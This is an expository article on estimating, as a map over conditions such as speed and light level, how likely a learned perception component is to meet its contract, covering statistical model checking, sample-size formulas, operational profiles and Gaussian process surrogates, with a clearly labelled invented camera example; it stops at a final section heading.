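# Mapping the probability that a learned component meets its contract across operating conditions

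## What a map shows that a single number hides

A learned component is a part of a larger system that is trained on data instead of programmed with explicit rules, such as the neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. Engineers usually describe its reliability with a single number, such as the percentage of people in a test set that the network finds. But the same network may find most people in clear daylight and miss most of them in fog, so the number depends on how much fog the test set contains. Methods from statistics and computer science replace this number with a map, which gives the reliability for each combination of conditions such as speed, light and sensor noise. Engineers can use the map to see in which conditions the component is reliable enough to use.

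### Contracts, and counting how often they hold

A component "works" if it meets its contract, which states what the component guarantees when certain assumptions about its inputs and surroundings hold. For example, a camera's contract might say that if an obstacle stands in the lane ahead and the lens is clean, the camera reports the obstacle before the vehicle comes within braking distance. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a perception contract more formally, as a set of acceptable outputs for each state of the vehicle. The real component's outputs must fall inside those sets over at least part of the space of environments, and any component whose outputs stay inside them must keep the whole system safe.

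*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for checking systems with learned parts. It defines a contract as a pair of logical formulas, an assumption A and a guarantee G. A run meets the contract if A implies G, so a run on which the assumption fails also meets it. If the assumptions included "in daylight", for example, the component would get a perfect score at night however it behaved. The conditions whose effect one wants to learn should therefore stay out of the assumptions and become the axes of the map.

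Real networks sometimes break their contracts, and the practical question is how often. Statistical model checking estimates this by running the system many times, checking each run against the contract, and counting the violations. Ordinary model checking instead explores every state a system can reach, which soon becomes infeasible for large systems. As Legay and Delahaye (2010) explain in *Statistical Model Checking*, the statistical method only requires being able to run the system, so a neural network can stay a black box.

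The price is the number of runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give a standard formula. To get within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, it suffices to make

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that comes to 18,445, and halving ε quadruples it. A sharper method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, needs fewer runs and keeps its promised accuracy whatever the true probability is. The textbook interval based on the bell curve does not. Budde and colleagues found that many tools rely on unsound methods of this kind, so their results are wrong more often than the stated error rate allows.

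Legay and Delahaye also warn that the runs must come from a definite probability distribution. Driving the camera around and counting successes does not meet this requirement, because nobody has fixed how often it is dark.

### From one figure to a map

One way out is to stop treating darkness as random. Fix the operating conditions, which are the measurable parameters of interest, such as speed and light level, and write them together as x. Let everything else vary from run to run: the obstacle's shape and colour, the background, the noise in the pixels. The chance that a run at x meets the contract is the satisfaction probability at x, and the satisfaction map is that probability as a function of the conditions:

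f(x) = Pr(contract met | conditions x)

Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti (2014), in *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains*, defined this object for random models of interacting populations, such as the spread of an infection, and called it the satisfaction function. They noted that classic statistical model checking gives its value at one fixed x only. (Each value f(x) is still an average, over everything that x leaves out.)

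The usual single figure is what remains after averaging the map:

average = ∫ f(x) w(x) dx

Here w(x), which software engineers call the operational profile, is the density with which condition x occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, write a classifier's overall failure probability as an integral of this kind. They then divide the input space into small cells and replace the integral with a sum over cells of the failure rate times the share of inputs that land there. They note that accuracy on a test set estimates this quantity only if the test set is a random sample of actual use. Often it isn't, because people who collect training data tend to balance it across categories. A published accuracy is then an average whose weights may be quite different from those on the road.

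Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how much such an average can hide. They trained the object detector YOLOv12 on a large collection of driving images and counted how many of the people in the validation images it found. Across all conditions, it found 16,101 of 24,650 (65.3%). It found 65.0% in clear daytime images, about 58% on rainy nights, and 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

The fog figure is rough because it rests on only 22 people, several of whom may have stood in the same picture. It is still hard to reconcile with 65%, because a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 0.08 to 0.45. The fog result barely affects the average, since those 22 people are less than a thousandth of the total. When Herd and colleagues weighted the figure for each situation by how often the situation occurred, they got 0.6532, which matches the pooled figure to four digits,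 as the integral implies.

Herd and colleagues sort conditions into boxes (rain or no rain, day or night) that together cover the operational design domain, or ODD, the documented conditions under which a system is designed to function. The boxes are easy to explain and counting within them is simple. But as they acknowledge, the number of boxes multiplies with every condition added, and many end up with almost no data. Speed and light also have no natural boundaries between boxes. Ten lux and twelve lux are nearly the same light level, so a run at one should count as evidence about the other, which is the reason to want a continuous map.

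### An invented camera

It helps to have a case where the true map is known, which no real component offers. The following example is invented. A camera must detect obstacles at speeds v from 5 to 30 metres per second and at light levels l from 0 to 4. The light level is the base-10 logarithm of the illumination in lux, so l = 1 means 10 lux, roughly a lit street at night, and l = 4 means 10,000 lux, which is daylight. This rectangle of speeds and light levels is the operating domain, the full set of conditions under study. The true map is

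f(v, l) = Φ(1.5 + 0.8l − 0.1v)

and the required level, the lowest satisfaction probability that anyone will accept, is 0.95.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from that distribution falls below z, so Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.645) ≈ 0.95.

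Suppose each run yields a margin, a number that measures how far the run exceeded the contract's requirement (positive) or fell short of it (negative). If the margins at fixed conditions scatter around their mean in a bell curve, the chance of a positive margin is Φ(mean margin ÷ standard deviation), which is a reason to expect this S-curve rather than another. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties*, use this formula for an aircraft autopilot and an adaptive controller. They acknowledge that the bell curve is an assumption and that it narrows the class of problems the method covers. In the invented example, the bracket is then the mean margin divided by the standard deviation. Multiplying the light by ten adds 0.8 to it, and each extra metre per second subtracts 0.1.

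Some values of the invented map:

| Light level l | v = 5 m/s | v = 15 m/s | v = 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 lux) | 0.841 | 0.500 | 0.067 |
| 1 (10 lux) | 0.964 | 0.788 | 0.242 |
| 2 (100 lux) | 0.995 | 0.945 | 0.540 |
| 3 (1,000 lux) | 0.9997 | 0.992 | 0.816 |
| 4 (10,000 lux) | above 0.9999 | 0.9993 | 0.955 |

Now suppose the invented vehicle always drives at 15 m/s, 90% of the time in daylight (l = 4) and 10% at night (l = 1). The average is

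0.9 × 0.9993 + 0.1 × 0.788 ≈ 0.978

which is comfortably above 0.95. At night, though, the camera breaks its contract in about one run in five. Out of 10,000 runs in this mix roughly 218 fail, and about 212 of those happen in the dark.

The 0.978 average is the right number for forecasting total failures across the whole mix of conditions, but not for deciding whether to drive tonight. It also depends on the timetable as well as the camera. If the share of night driving rose from 10% to 24%, the average would drop below 0.95 without any change to the camera.

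The map gives the limit directly. A condition is acceptable when Φ(1.5 + 0.8l − 0.1v) ≥ 0.95. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95 and Φ always increases, that is the same as

1.5 + 0.8l − 0.1v ≥ 1.645

0.8l ≥ 0.145 + 0.1v

l ≥ 0.18 + 0.125v

to two decimals in the constant. The true boundary of the invented example is therefore a straight line. At 5 m/s the camera needs about 6 lux, at 15 m/s about 110 lux, and at 30 m/s something like 8,500 lux, so at top speed it is a daylight instrument. About 41% of the operating domain lies on the good side of the line. With a real component nobody knows the line, and the work consists of finding it from a limited number of runs.

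### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a camera meets its contract in 97 of 100 tests at one fixed condition. The best estimate of the satisfaction probability is 0.97, above the required 0.95. If every value between 0 and 1 was equally plausible before the tests, there is about a 75% chance that the true value is also above 0.95.

The 0.97 estimates how often the camera meets the contract at this condition. The 75% measures how strongly the data support the claim that this rate is above the required level. More runs reduce the tester's uncertainty without changing the camera. With 970 successes in 1,000 runs, the estimate is still 0.97, but the confidence is above 99%. A tester can also be highly confident that a component performs badly. A few hundred runs at the night condition of the invented example would leave almost no doubt that the success rate there is below 0.95.

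Mistaking the observed success rate for the true probability causes errors near the boundary. At v = 15 and l = 2, the invented camera's true satisfaction probability is 0.945, just below the required 0.95. A tester who does 100 runs there and accepts an observed rate of 0.95 or higher would wrongly accept the condition about 53% of the time.

Vin and colleagues define the two separately. Their procedures take a confidence level c and return a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. A procedure is sound if, over many repetitions, the bound is correct at least a fraction c of the time. So c describes how often the procedure is right, whereas the 75% above is a degree of belief about one camera. These are calculated differently, but both describe what we know rather than a property of the camera. For a simulated emergency-braking system, they report that the safety contract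 holds with probability at least 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. The "camera" in that system is the true distance plus a little random noise, so the result shows how the method works but is not evidence about a real network. The 94.59% is also a single figure for a chosen mix of scenes. In 35% of them, the assumed guarantees of the radar and laser sensors already imply that the distance estimate is accurate, so testing focuses on the other 65%.

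At every point, a map needs both a predicted probability that the contract is met and a measure of how far to trust that prediction. Quindlen and colleagues compute the two separately for each operating condition.

### Where the methods came from

Counting how many runs satisfy a logical specification goes back to work by Younes and Simmons and by Hérault and colleagues in the early 2000s. Methods for finding a boundary developed separately. In *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (2005), Bryan, Schneider and colleagues looked for the values of seven cosmological parameters that fit the measured background radiation of the universe. Each trial took about three minutes to compute, and they needed to know only where the misfit crossed a threshold, so they chose trials that would help locate the crossing. Later authors call this kind of task level set estimation.

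Bortolussi and colleagues brought whole maps to model checking in 2014 with smoothed model checking, which uses runs at some conditions to predict the satisfaction probability at others. In Piho and Hillston's *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (2021), the reference map for a small epidemic model with two parameters took 2,000 runs at each of 400 points, or 800,000 in all. Smoothed model checking produced a map in good agreement with it from 1,440 runs.

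This work did not involve neural networks at first. In 2017, Quindlen and colleagues mapped conventional systems: the controller, the autopilot, and a team of drones dividing up tasks in the wind. Work on learned components picked up in the 2020s, partly through research on contracts. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), on vision-based aircraft landing, acknowledges that real perception is unlikely to conform fully to its contract and estimates by sampling how often it does. With n samples, the true rate is at least the observed rate minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the amount subtracted is about 0.04. That rate, too, is an average over the mix of states and environments the sampler draws from.

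## Setting up the test: conditions, outcome and required level

Before the first run, testers must decide which operating conditions form the map's axes, which other conditions vary at random, what to record from each run, and what probability of meeting the contract is high enough. Each decision affects the map or the amount of testing it requires, and more runs do not make up for a bad decision.

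### Choosing the axes

A parameter is worth including as an axis if it affects the outcome, testers can set it, and the vehicle can measure it in use. For example, a vehicle without a light sensor can't check whether it meets a limit like "at least 110 lux at 15 m/s".

For aircraft, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, sort the candidates into environmental parameters (weather, brightness, blur), operational ones (altitude, speed, pitch) and system health (a failed sensor, say). Each gets a range of admissible values. Their example is a learned component for take-off, specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so either the component is not for them or the range is wrong. There is also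 too little take-off data from below sea level, so the learned model itself only covers altitudes from zero up. (A parameter missing from the list altogether is worse, since unfamiliar data can then look familiar.)

Each extra axis multiplies the work, so long lists have to be shortened. *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection* (2026), on finding targets in aerial images with many colour bands, does this in two steps. The first ran 6,804 combinations of seven parameters in each of four landscapes (forest, city, countryside and desert) and ranked the parameters by their correlation with detection performance. The second sampled the top-ranked parameters finely to find where performance drops sharply. The correlations barely differed between landscapes. However, correlation only picks up steady trends, so brightness could rank low even for a camera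 that fails in both very dim and very bright light.

Morris screening avoids that problem. It changes one parameter at a time, from many starting points, and averages the absolute changes in the outcome. In *Towards Enriching Design-Time Models with Evidence from Simulation and Operational Activities* (2026), ground friction scored 2.44, a controller setting 2.31 and nominal speed 1.80. Friction scored highest, but a vehicle can hardly measure the grip of a road it has not reached. Testers would have to use a substitute, such as whether the road is wet or dry, or let friction vary randomly. *A Conceptual Framework for Refining Influence Knowledge from Simulation Evidence* (2026) also uses such scores to decide how finely to explore each parameter.

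*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online US federal code (eCFR), is a real example of these choices. Most new cars must meet it from September 2029. In its August 2026 text, cars must brake for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. The pedestrian tests take place in daylight of at least 2,000 lux or in darkness of at most 0.2 lux, on a dry track without rain or fog. These light levels exclude the car's own headlamps, and any map with a light axis has to specify whether headlamps count. The two bands may be enough for a minimum standard, but they leave out light levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux. Between 5 and 20 m/s, the invented camera's boundary runs from about 6 to about 480 lux, entirely within that gap.

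### What stays random

Whatever is not an axis, and not held fixed, varies from run to run. Inatsu, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2021), in *Active learning for distributionally robust level-set estimation*, consider products whose makers can set every variable during development but lose control of some of them in use. Call those variables w, and let m(x, w) be the margin at operating conditions x. Then the satisfaction map is

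f(x) = ∫ 1[m(x, w) > 0] p(w) dw

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and p(w) is the density with which w occurs. The density is inside the integral, so changing it changes the map.

Suppose the invented camera, at 15 m/s and 100 lux, detects 98% of pale obstacles and 90% of dark ones. If 56% of obstacles are pale, the satisfaction probability is 0.945, as in the earlier table. If 70% are pale, it is 0.956, and the camera now meets the required 0.95. When nobody knows p(w), Inatsu and colleagues take the lowest value of f(x) over all distributions within a chosen distance of a best guess. If the share of pale obstacles could be up to ten percentage points below 56%, that worst case is 0.937. Using the worst case makes the permitted region smaller, and someone still has to choose the distance.

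Sometimes averaging over a variable is unacceptable whatever its distribution. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a train's detector that is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 10⁸. It misses people with light skin once in 10¹⁰ cases and people with dark skin twice in 10⁸. If the groups are equal in size, the average miss rate is about 10⁻⁸, which roughly meets the limit even though the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. In this case the detector has to meet the requirement for each group, so testers need a separate map for each.

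Calculating a probability also requires a distribution, which gives how often each condition occurs, and not just a range. The US braking standard allows tests at "any" temperature between 0 and 40 °C. That range is enough for a rule that a car must pass whichever test the regulator picks, but not for calculating how likely the car is to pass.

Some of the randomness comes from the test equipment. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel computation as reasons why a test can end differently when repeated in the same simulator. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of the scenarios run in CARLA, a driving simulator, were potentially unstable in this way. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes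 that results also differ between simulators and mentions discarding unstable tests as an existing remedy.

Discarding the tests that flip would damage a map, because it would mostly remove conditions in the middle of the scale. Two repeats disagree half the time at a satisfaction probability of 0.5, but only about 2% of the time at 0.99. It is better to find the source of the flipping, which testers can do by repeating a run with the obstacle, the background and the sensor noise all held fixed. Any variation that remains comes from the simulator and is not evidence about the camera on the road.

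### Pass or fail, or by how much

The outcome of a run can be a pass/fail verdict or a margin. For an autopilot that must stay within 55 feet of its starting altitude, Quindlen and colleagues set the margin to 55 minus the largest deviation during the run. An aircraft whose largest deviation is 40 feet has a margin of 15.

Pass/fail verdicts are easier to obtain than margins. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, point out that verdicts are available even when the system is a black box or when a person judges the runs by eye. But one pass at one setting gives little information about the probability of passing there, so testers have to repeat runs at the same setting, which leaves fewer for other settings. In their autopilot work, Quindlen and colleagues use margins so that they need only one run per setting.

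How many runs the tester saves by recording margins instead of verdicts depends on what the tester assumes about the margins. For the invented camera at 15 m/s and 100 lux, if the margins follow a bell curve with a known spread, verdicts require about 4.2 times as many runs as margins for the same precision. If the tester must estimate the spread from those same runs, the factor drops to about 1.9.

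Quindlen and colleagues get closer to the larger saving by assuming that the spread is the same at every setting, so that all runs help estimate it. This could easily be false for a camera, because images get noisier in the dark. Suppose the mean margin is 1.6 and the tester assumes a spread of 1 when it is actually 1.5. The map then shows a probability of 0.945 where the true value is 0.86, which is dangerous because it overstates how likely the component is to meet its contract.

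Margins are also harder to define for detectors, because a detector may miss the obstacle entirely. The invented camera's margin is the distance at which it first reports the obstacle, minus the braking distance, so a miss has no margin. Treating a miss as a report at distance zero gives the margin the right sign, but all the misses at a given speed then have the same margin, and the bell curve fits badly. Where a margin exists, it is still worth recording. Its sign gives the verdict, and testers can look at how the margins scatter before deciding whether to rely on them.

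### Runs with nothing to judge

Some runs produce neither a pass nor a fail. If no obstacle appeared, the camera had nothing to detect.

*An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford, 2022) studies a self-driving car waiting to join a main road at a T-junction. The margin is the closest distance to an approaching car, minus a safe distance. If the waiting car detects that merging would bring it too close, it waits, and the closest distance is undefined. So failures occur only when the other car starts beyond sensor range and arrives too fast.

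A tempting fix is to give the undefined runs some arbitrary positive margin. This creates a cliff at the edge of the undefined region. The usual tool for fitting margins is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives each point a predicted value and an uncertainty, and in its standard forms it copes badly with cliffs. Sadeghi and colleagues use two Gaussian processes instead. One estimates the probability that a run at x is defined at all. The other learns the margin from the defined runs only. Together they give

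Pr(failure at x) = Pr(defined at x) × Pr(margin < 0 at x, given that it is defined)

In the T-junction example, the true failure probability over all approaching cars was 0.0382. The two-stage model estimated 0.038 and stopped after 81 runs on average. Two alternatives, the version with filled-in margins and a plain classifier of failures, also came close to the true probability, but neither met the stopping rule within 150 iterations. On a simpler test function, the filled-in version stopped after about 20 runs with an estimate of 0.019, when the true value was 0.037. Both examples are noise-free formulas with known answers, so they are good evidence for the two-stage idea but little guide to how many runs a real vehicle would need.

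The formula counts undefined runs as non-failures, which can overstate a component's reliability. Suppose the invented camera makes 100 runs at one condition. No obstacle appears in 60 of them, and the camera detects the obstacle in 34 of the other 40. The formula gives 0.94 because only 6 of the 100 runs are failures, but most of the other 94 had no obstacle to detect. The detection rate is 34 out of 40, or 0.85. The map for a camera should use the detection rate, which is easy to measure by putting an obstacle in every run. The T-junction is harder because the car controls whether it merges, and a car that never merged would record no failures. That case should have two maps, one for how often the car merges and one for how safely it merges when it does.

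### The required level, and how much of the map it needs

The required level depends on the safety of the whole system. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 moves the invented camera's boundary from l ≥ 0.18 + 0.125v to l ≥ 1.03 + 0.125v, so the camera needs seven times as much light at every speed. At 15 m/s it needs about 810 lux instead of 110, and above roughly 24 m/s no light level in the operating domain is enough.

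If the map is used only to decide where the camera may operate, it only needs to show whether the value at each condition is above or below the required level. Budde and colleagues show how to turn any sound confidence interval into a test of this. The answer is yes if the whole interval is above the level, no if the whole interval is below it, and "unknown" otherwise.

The number of runs this takes varies enormously. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula, which in terms of a true satisfaction probability p and a required level q reads

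n ≥ (z₁√(p(1−p)) + z₂√(q(1−q)))² / (p − q)²

The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on the tolerated rates of the two possible errors, and both equal 1.645 if each rate is 5%. For q = 0.95 this gives:

| True satisfaction probability | Runs needed to tell it from 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 46 |
| 0.90 | 291 |
| 0.94 | about 5,600 |
| 0.96 | about 4,600 |
| 0.99 | 171 |

The formula uses a normal approximation, so the small entries are rough. Testers can usually identify a bad condition in fewer runs than they need to confirm a good one. Even if a camera never fails, a tester needs 59 successes in a row at one condition to claim 0.95 with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the true success probability is exactly at the required level, no number of runs can show which side it falls on, so testers have to specify a band around that level within which they accept either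 answer.

Looking only for the boundary saves runs, but it commits the tester to one required level. If someone later raises that level from 0.95 to 0.99, most of the runs will be in the wrong place. Forecasting the total number of failures in use also requires the whole map.

### How often each condition occurs

Such a forecast also needs the operational profile, which is the distribution over the axes. Wiesbrock's example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%.

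The right proportions are easy to look up for two animals but not for a railway, and Wiesbrock proposes a way to write them down. The method starts from an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur (tracks, signals, weather, people) with their properties and relations. The ontology divides the ODD into classes of situation, and each class gets a probability. In the animal example, if 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the class "black dog" gets 1/7.

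Nobody could fill in such a number for every combination of track, signal and weather, so the modeller specifies only how often each value occurs on its own and simple functions for how one factor influences another. An algorithm then computes the joint probabilities. For the invented camera, the modeller would enter the hours spent at each light level, the time spent at each speed, and a rule that people drive more slowly at night. Without that rule, the model would overestimate how often people drive fast in the dark, the conditions in which the camera performs worst.

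Wiesbrock would refine the classes until the failure rate is roughly constant within each one, but admits that this can hardly be achieved in practice. The argument for trying anyway is that a rough model is better than none, and Wiesbrock reports earlier experiments on a simple example that support it.

The same model can be used to correct old test results by giving each class a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its share of the test set. For the tester with 900 cats, the weights are about 0.63 for cats and 4.29 for dogs, and the weighted accuracy is 90.7%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on only 100 dogs. The 1,000 images give an estimate about as precise as 335 random ones would. Weighting also cannot correct for a class that the tests left out.

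### What a plain grid costs

The simplest way to draw the map is to lay a grid over the operating domain and repeat the test at every point. To estimate a satisfaction probability p to within ε at 95% confidence, the textbook formula asks for

n ≈ 1.96² p(1 − p) / ε²

runs. For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 that is 138.3, so 139 runs. A grid of 20 speeds by 20 light levels has 400 points and takes 55,600 runs. At a minute per run, that is 39 days of non-stop simulation.

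This is the optimistic figure. It uses the bell-curve interval that Budde and colleagues advise against, and it assumes that the tester already knows the answer is near 0.9. Other choices cost more:

| Method, for a precision of ±0.05 | Runs per point | 20 × 20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula, p near 0.9 | 139 | 55,600 |
| Clopper–Pearson interval, observed rate near 0.9 | about 160 | about 64,000 |
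| Clopper–Pearson interval, p unknown | about 400 | about 160,000 |
| Textbook formula, 95% confidence in all 400 points at once | 530 | 212,000 |
| The bound ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), any p | 738 | 295,200 |

The fourth row is there because, with 95% confidence at each point separately, about 20 of the 400 intervals still miss the true probability. A margin of ±0.05 is also of little use near a required level of 0.95, where an estimate of 0.92 doesn't settle whether the component meets that level. Narrowing the margin to ±0.01 around 0.95 takes 1,825 runs per point by the textbook formula, or 730,000 for the grid.

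A grid becomes impractical as axes are added. A third axis with 20 values raises the 55,600 runs to 1.1 million. Quindlen and colleagues use a grid of 40,401 settings for a controller with two uncertain parameters and one of 937,692 for an autopilot with four. At 139 runs per setting, the controller's grid would take 5.6 million runs, whereas their method for predicting the controller's map used 450 runs.

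A grid also distributes its runs poorly, because it uses 139 at each point regardless of how many are needed. In about a third of the invented operating domain, the satisfaction probability is below 0.8, and 46 runs or fewer would show that the camera is not good enough. At a point where the probability is 0.94, the tester would need thousands of runs to tell whether it is.

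## Estimating the whole map from a limited number of runs

With a grid, testers estimate each point separately, so the 139 runs at 10 lux add nothing to the estimate at 12 lux. If they are willing to assume that the map changes gradually, they can use each run as evidence about all the conditions near it. To do this, they need a surrogate, which is a statistical model that takes little compute. They fit it to the runs made so far and use it to predict the rest of the map. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process.

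### How one run informs its neighbours

Margins are the simplest case. Let g(x) be the mean margin at conditions x, which nobody knows before testing. A Gaussian process treats this unknown function as random: for any list of conditions, the values of g there jointly follow a bell curve in several dimensions. Two ingredients fix the distribution. One is a mean, usually zero everywhere, and the other is a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between g(x) and g(x′). The most common kernel is the squared exponential:

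k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2λ²))

Here σ² is the variance of g at any point before the first run, and λ is the length scale, the distance over which values stay related. The correlation between two points is 0.88 at a distance of half a length scale, 0.61 at one and 0.14 at two. With several axes, each usually gets its own length scale, because a change of one metre per second and a tenfold change in light are not comparable.

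A run at x returns a margin y, which is g(x) plus noise with variance ε². After n runs, the rules for bell curves give the prediction at any new condition x\* in closed form. Quindlen and colleagues use these standard formulas for the mean μ and the variance Σ:

μ(x\*) = k\*ᵀ (K + ε²I)⁻¹ y

Σ(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + ε²I)⁻¹ k\*

K is the n × n table of kernel values between the tested conditions, k\* lists the kernel values between x\* and each tested condition, y lists the observed margins, and I is the identity matrix. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the observed margins. The variance is σ² before any runs and falls as runs accumulate near x\*. The variance formula does not include the observed margins, so once the kernel is fixed, the stated uncertainty depends only on which conditions were tested and does not widen after a surprising result.

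Take the invented camera at 15 m/s, so that only the light varies. Let σ² = 4, ε² = 1 and λ = 1, which is one tenfold change in light. A single run at 10 lux returns a margin of 1.5. The formulas then reduce to μ = 1.5k/5 and Σ = 4 − k²/5:

| Light | Predicted mean margin | Variance of that prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 12 lux | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| 100 lux | 0.73 | 2.82 |
| 1,000 lux | 0.16 | 3.94 |

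The prediction at 10 lux is 1.20 instead of 1.5 because the model treats part of a single result as noise. At 1,000 lux, the run barely changes the prediction.

A second run at 10 lux lowers the variance there from 0.80 to 0.444. A second run at 12 lux instead lowers the variance at 10 lux to 0.451, which is nearly as good, but one at 100 lux lowers it only to 0.74. One run per setting can therefore be enough when the spacing is small compared with the length scale, because testers lose very little by spreading their runs out instead of repeating them, and they learn about more of the map.

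The benefit depends on the length scale, which testers rarely know. If λ is 2 instead of 1, the same run at 10 lux lowers the variance at 100 lux to 1.51 instead of 2.82, so the model becomes more confident without any new evidence. The usual remedy is maximum likelihood: choose the λ, σ and ε under which the observed margins are most probable. The quantity to maximise is

−½ yᵀ(K + ε²I)⁻¹y − ½ ln|K + ε²I| + constant

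The first term rewards functions flexible enough to follow the data, and the second penalises flexibility. With few runs, very different length scales can score about equally well, and noise may determine which scores best. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) examines the fragility of this step.

### From margins to probabilities

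With bell-curve noise, the satisfaction probability would be Φ(g(x)/ε) if g(x) were known, as in the invented example.

But the runs only narrow g(x) down to a bell curve of its own, with mean μ and variance Σ. The margin of a future run is

y = g(x) + noise

and is therefore the sum of two independent bell-curve variables. Such a sum also follows a bell curve, and the variances add up, so y has mean μ and variance Σ + ε². The chance that it is positive is

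p = Φ(μ / √(Σ + ε²))

With μ = 0.5, Σ = 0.09 and ε = 0.4, √(Σ + ε²) = √0.25 = 0.5, so p = Φ(0.5/0.5) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. Ignoring the uncertainty about the mean would give Φ(0.5/0.4) = Φ(1.25) ≈ 0.89.

The lower figure is the right forecast for the next run, but it reflects both the component's failures and the tester's uncertainty about the mean margin. If further runs confirmed the mean of 0.5, Σ would shrink and p would rise towards 0.89. Until then, the 95% range for the mean margin is about −0.09 to 1.09, which corresponds to satisfaction probabilities from 0.41 to 0.997. There is about a 30% chance that the true satisfaction probability is above 0.95.

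To track that ignorance, Quindlen and colleagues compute an approximate variance of the satisfaction probability at each setting. They advise against reading it as an exact error bound and use it to rank the predictions from least to most trustworthy. The ranking works reasonably well. For the adaptive controller, they discarded the 5% of settings with the highest variance, and the average error over the rest fell by 12–22%. Discarding 10% lowered it by 40%. (They also use the variance to choose new runs.)

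### When a run only gives pass or fail

Without margins, testers can still put a Gaussian process on a hidden, or latent, function g(x) and convert it into a probability:

f(x) = Φ(g(x))

One can picture g(x) as the mean of a margin with normal noise of standard deviation 1, of which the tester sees only the sign. Pass/fail data can be modelled this way even if no such margin exists, because any map f with values strictly between 0 and 1 has a latent function g(x) = Φ⁻¹(f(x)). Φ then only changes the scale, and the substantive assumption is that g varies as the kernel describes. When the data are measured margins, the model also assumes that their noise is normally distributed, which may be false.

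If m runs at x produce s passes, the probability of that count is binomial:

Pr(s passes | g) = C(m, s) Φ(g)ˢ (1 − Φ(g))ᵐ⁻ˢ

C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s runs out of m. Bortolussi and colleagues put the counts directly into this formula instead of first converting them to observed rates. With observed rates, 10 passes out of 10 would give a rate of 1, whose latent value is infinite. In the binomial formula, the same result is only moderately strong evidence that g is high.

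With verdicts instead of margins, the simple formulas for μ and Σ no longer apply. Those formulas work because multiplying a bell curve for g by a bell curve for the noise gives another bell curve. Verdicts replace the noise curve with S-curves, and the product is lopsided. Predicting the map at a new point then requires averaging over the latent values at all the tested conditions at once, which for 144 conditions is an integral in 144 dimensions.

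Three methods replace the lopsided distribution with a bell curve:

- Laplace's method finds the peak of the distribution and fits a bell curve to the curvature there.
- Expectation propagation replaces the S-curve factors one at a time. It removes one approximate factor, puts the true one back, and chooses a new bell curve with the same mean and variance as the result. It cycles through the factors until nothing changes.
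- Variational inference searches among bell curves for the one closest to the true distribution, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

The choice of approximation can matter when the estimate is close to a required level. Suppose there is only one condition, and the latent value starts with mean 0 and variance 1, so that every satisfaction probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After 20 passes in 20 runs, the exact estimate is 21/22 ≈ 0.955. Expectation propagation gives 0.953 if it treats the 20 results as one factor. Laplace's method gives 0.943, because the peak of the lopsided distribution lies below its mean. If the required level is 0.95, the first two estimates meet it and the third does not.

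An exact solution exists. *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normal distributions* (2018) shows that the lopsided distribution belongs to a known family when the model uses Φ, and *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) extends the result to Gaussian processes. Using the solution still requires computing multivariate normal probabilities with one dimension per observation, which *Scalable computation of predictive probabilities in probit models with Gaussian process priors* (2020) describes as challenging when there are many observations. The exact solution is realistic for a few dozen runs, but testers use approximations for thousands.

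Recent work also avoids the problem by changing the model slightly. *Decentralized Gaussian Process Classification and an Application in Subsea Robotics* (2025) replaces Φ with the logistic S-curve and adds an auxiliary random variable for each observation. With these variables given, the verdicts behave like normally distributed data. The paper on brittleness instead turns each verdict into an artificial continuous measurement, applies the exact margin formulas, and converts the predictions back into probabilities. This method requires a careful choice of the setting that controls how much certainty each verdict carries.

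### Smoothed model checking

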